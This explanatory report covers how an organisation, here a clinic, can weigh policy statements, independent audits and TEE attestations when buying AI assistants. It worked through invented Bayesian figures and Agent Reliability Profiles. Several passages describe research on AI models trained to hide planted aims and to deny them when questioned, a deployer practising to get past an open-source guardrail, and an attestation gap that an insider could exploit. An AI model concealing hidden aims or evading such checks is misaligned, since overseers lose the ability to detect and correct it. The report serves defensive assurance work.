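*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying an agent by its approval log rather than its settings. An agent counts as under human control if reviewers take time over its proposals and sometimes edit or reject them, but as more autonomous than its settings suggest if they accept everything by reflex. An organisation can test this fairly easily by slipping wrong but harmless proposals into the queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The clinic could use invented letters containing wrong doses, though its doctors would reasonably want a promise that nobody will use the results to punish them.

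An attestation about refusals can mislead a buyer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) with a guardrail, a program that checks requests and replies for unsafe content. The TEE signed a statement that the guardrail had run, and verification detected every simulated attempt to alter the guardrail, the statement or the reply. But Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. The guardrail also has to be open source, so a dishonest deployer can practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety.

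Hidden aims are the hardest to rule out. For *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that the models did not admit to when asked. An AI investigator's success at finding these behaviours varied greatly with how the researchers had trained them in, and training the models harder not to confess made the behaviours more difficult to find. Nobody knows how a hidden aim in a commercial model would have arisen, so nobody can say which success rate would apply.

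### How much each kind of evidence should change a reader's mind

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether a seller really deletes patients' messages. Before seeing any evidence, the clinic estimates that 60 of 100 such sellers are truthful about this. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Truthful sellers that would have it | Untruthful sellers that would have it | Belief that a seller with it is truthful |
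|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | 95% (57 of 60) | 85% (34 of 40) | 57 of 91, or 63% |
| Clean report from a dependent assessor | 95% (57 of 60) | 60% (24 of 40) | 57 of 81, or 70% |
| Clean report from an independent assessor | 90% (54 of 60) | 15% (6 of 40) | 54 of 60, or 90% |

Each row starts from the same 60% and considers one piece of evidence alone. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is about 1.12 for the policy statement, 1.58 for the dependent report and 6 for the independent one. The clinic's starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying these odds by the independent report's ratio of 6 gives 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

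If a seller has both a policy statement and a clean independent report, both ratios can be applied if the assessor searched the seller's servers and was equally accurate whether or not the seller had published a policy. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.12 and then by 6 gives odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%. Of the 91 sellers with a policy, the assessor would pass about 51 of the 57 truthful ones and 5 of the 34 untruthful ones.

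An assessor that merely read the policy and found it satisfactory would pass all 91, so the clinic's belief should stay at 63%, however independent the assessor is. Ten more assessors who read the same document would add nothing either, but someone who multiplied the odds by 1.12 for the policy and again for each of their ten reports would reach 84%. The ratio for a second piece of evidence has to compare how often truthful and untruthful sellers that already have the first piece also have the second.

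Most real cases fall in between. An assessor might search every server on the seller's list, but if the seller forgot to list a backup, the list, the policy and the report will all be wrong for the same reason. The clinic can ask the assessor what it checked beyond what the seller supplied.

Arguments about hidden aims can also share a weakness. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of them. Anthropic rates each reason as supporting "unlikely" at most, but concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. However, the arguments from earlier models and from the tests both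 depend on Anthropic's ability to recognise misalignment, so a kind that its methods can't detect would defeat both.

### How the three kinds support one another

Evidence is more useful when each piece fills a gap in the others. The policy statement sets the standard, the assessor judges whether the code or model meets it, and the attestation shows that the version the assessor examined is the one running. Without an attestation, the deployer could run a different program after the assessment. The assessor is needed too, because an attestation alone may identify a program that nobody outside the deployer has read.

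WhatsApp's AI features, which can summarise private messages on Meta's servers, are covered by a policy statement, a third-party assessment and a verifiable attestation. Meta promised that not even its own staff could read the messages. The security firm NCC Group (2025) examined whether Meta's assurances held, mainly by reading source code, and its review covered the system prompts and what the servers log. Meta (2025) describes an attestation in which the user's device compares the server's measurement with a ledger kept by a third party before it connects.

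A second firm's audit shows why the assessor's part is necessary. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the server loaded configuration files after the processor had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used these files to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have passed verification. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, both auditors concluded that the system's security still depends on trust, including trust that Meta isn't colluding with other parties.

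### The clinic's purchase

Suppose the clinic's seller has signed a detailed contract, an independent assessor has read the seller's code, and the seller's server runs that code in a TEE. The seller's three promises could still fail, each at a different point.

The evidence that the system keeps no patient data is incomplete because the assessor examined only the seller. The contract can set a clear standard, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is a good model because it rules out keeping a user's data after the reply, even in logs or for debugging. The attestation shows that the seller's server started the program that the assessor read, but this program sends every message to the developer's model. The clinic needs an assessment that also covers the developer's servers.

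The clinic needs evidence that the system runs the named model. The contract gives the exact version, and the assessor tested that version, but the seller's attestation covers only the program that sends requests to the developer. Unless the developer supplies its own attestation or proof, the clinic has to rely on the developer's word and on outside checks for whether the model has changed.

The contract's policy is that a person approves everything. The assessor confirmed that the software won't send a letter without approval, and the attestation shows that this software started. But the contract doesn't define "approves", so a doctor who clicks through sixty letters in five minutes satisfies it. The seller can't solve this alone because the people approving the letters work for the clinic. The clinic has to write its own standard for reviewing a letter and test its doctors with planted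 errors.

### When evidence expires

All this evidence concerns a particular version of a system at a particular time. When something changes, the clinic should know which findings depended on what changed, but it doesn't have to discard the rest.

| Change | Findings it should void | Findings that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tests of behaviour; any proof tied to the old weights | The review of how the seller's code handles data |
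| New system prompt | Tests of behaviour | Model identity; data handling |
| New tool, such as access to a pharmacy's ordering system | Tests of behaviour; the reviews of data handling and approval | Model identity |
| Safeguard weakened or switched off | Every finding that relied on it | Model identity |
| New attack on the processor | Attestations from affected machines | Test results; the review of the code |

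A new attack can make evidence outdated even if the system has not changed. For example, the flaw in attested TLS that became public in July 2026 affected WhatsApp's service after both firms had audited it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way users reach the system. If one of these changes materially, the finding should automatically be suspended until someone reviews it. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change. If every small adjustment voided a finding, a frequently updated assistant would rarely have a valid one.

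Some reports already state the conditions under which their findings hold. METR's 5 November 2026 review of automated research covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so its conclusion about current risk was nearly four months old when it appeared. When METR reviewed Anthropic's previous report, it promised a further update if the public version changed enough to materially affect its opinion. A condition can also extend a finding to later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a specified scope. A reader who relies on such an extension should check who decides whether a new model falls within that scope.

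### Monitoring and revocation

How often to recheck something depends on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring configuration and behaviour continuously with automated tools.

Anthropic failed to run filters on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, which shows why periodic reviews are not enough. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, the company retroactively worsened its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Readers of the earlier rating had therefore been relying on a finding that was already wrong. An automated check that every conversation had passed through a filter might have caught the gap within a day.

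Anyone who discovers that a finding no longer holds has to withdraw it in a way that readers will notice. Attestations suit this well. Schnabl and colleagues point out that users' software can reject a measured software image once researchers find a flaw in it. The clinic's software can also refuse a new version until an assessor has examined the change.

Revocation also depends on the nonce, a random number that shows an attestation is fresh. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system originally lacked one, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them indefinitely to impersonate the service. Meta has since added a nonce to every attestation.

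A report in the clinic's filing cabinet has no such mechanism. For each document, the clinic should record which version it covers, when to check it again and who must announce changes. The contract can require the seller to give notice before changing the model, prompt, tools or safeguards, and can require a doctor to review every message until somebody has repeated the relevant tests.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

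Chan and colleagues did not settle when to revoke an agent's certificate. Hsu and colleagues propose an answer for banks and other financial firms in a working draft from September 2026. Hsu is a former acting head of a US banking regulator, and several co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

An Agent Reliability Profile is a signed document claiming that one deployed agent works reliably within four limits: how much it does without human involvement, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The Profile covers the deployment rather than the model, so two banks that use the same model need separate Profiles. The agent must also pass certain minimum tests, and a good average score can't make up for failing one of them.

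The evidence behind a Profile can reach three levels:

- **Level 1, asserted:** the institution compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, without running any tests.
- **Level 2, validated:** the institution tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3, verified:** a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests there.

Each of the four limits gets its own level, and the agent's overall level is the lowest of them. If an assessor has verified three limits but the institution has only asserted the fourth, the agent is at Level 1. "Validated" means that the institution did its own testing. These levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers.

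A Profile has an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that void it. These changes usually include a new setting, a more consequential type of action, the loss of a critical control, a new owner, and a change to the model or its harness that could alter tested behaviour. The Profiles in the draft's two worked examples last for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first.

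Another example is a bank's agent for sorting out failed payments. It may read records, draft text and write internal notes, but may not move money or contact customers. Its credential refers to its Profile, so the payments platform can check what the agent is allowed to do. When the vendor releases a new model version, which is a change on the list, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. The bank's governance committee sees the suspension the same day.

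When many agents share one platform, the platform has its own Profile. If that Profile becomes void, so do the Profiles of all the agents that depend on it. The clinic's contract could similarly require a new review at this clinic if the seller's shared controls fail at another.

The proposal still needs testing on real deployments. Hsu and colleagues have not settled who would qualify as an independent assessor, or which changes require a full retest rather than a partial one. They also acknowledge that an agent may drift between checks. A change can trigger a retest only if the institution learns of it, and a vendor might update a model without telling the institution.

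### How much evidence to demand

A clinic can also use the invented figures to judge when stronger evidence is worth its price. If it picks a seller at random, it has a 40% chance of choosing an untruthful one. That chance falls to 37% if the clinic requires a policy statement, 30% if it requires a clean dependent report, and 10% if it requires a clean independent report. If the independent report adds $100,000 to the clinic's costs, it pays for itself only when an untruthful seller would cost the clinic more than about $333,000. If 200 clinics share the cost, the threshold for each clinic falls to about $1,700.

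Deeper audits cost far more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even a limited audit of a leading AI developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a more thorough one costs at least $1 million. The clinic can't commission these, but it can choose a seller whose developer has had one.

The stakes depend on both what a system can do and how independently it acts. Hsu and colleagues rank actions largely by how hard they are to undo, from reading records to moving money and creating other agents. On that scale alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that prepares bank transfers for one-click approval, although access to sensitive data can still make a read-only agent dangerous.

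At low stakes, such as drafting the clinic's newsletter without any patient data, a dated policy statement in the contract and a short trial are probably enough. For referral letters that doctors read before sending, the clinic should ask for more:

- a contract with damages for broken promises
- an assessment of data handling at both the seller and the developer
- a test on the clinic's own kinds of messages
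- a delivery log that the seller can't edit

If the assistant will answer patients without review, the clinic should also demand independent tests of the deployed version, with separate results for rare but dangerous topics such as children's doses. It needs an attestation or proof that the tested version is the one running, and continuous monitoring, with people taking over the work when something changes. Some uses, such as prescribing controlled drugs without a doctor, may require more certainty than any current evidence can provide. The clinic should not use the assistant for those tasks.

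### When the deployer has no evidence

Missing evidence can be informative. In the invented example, 3 of the 60 truthful sellers and 6 of the 40 untruthful ones publish no policy, so the clinic's belief in a seller without one should fall from 60% to 33%, whereas a published policy raised it by only three points. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide.

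However, a seller's refusal to provide evidence is a worse sign than missing evidence. A new company may have no assessor's report because it can't afford one or because no customer has asked. The clinic should therefore ask for something an honest seller can supply cheaply, such as a list of every company that receives patients' messages, or a contract term that makes the seller pay if it keeps those messages. A seller that refuses both is a poor choice even if its assistant performs well.

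Hsu and colleagues classify an agent without specified limits as "unprofiled". The institution must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally document that it accepts a high risk. The clinic can follow the same rule. It can also create some evidence itself by testing the assistant on invented messages, with no real patient data and no ability to send anything. No seller can prove that its model has no hidden aims, so the clinic's best protection against them is to limit what the assistant can reach and make sure that somebody can undo what it does.
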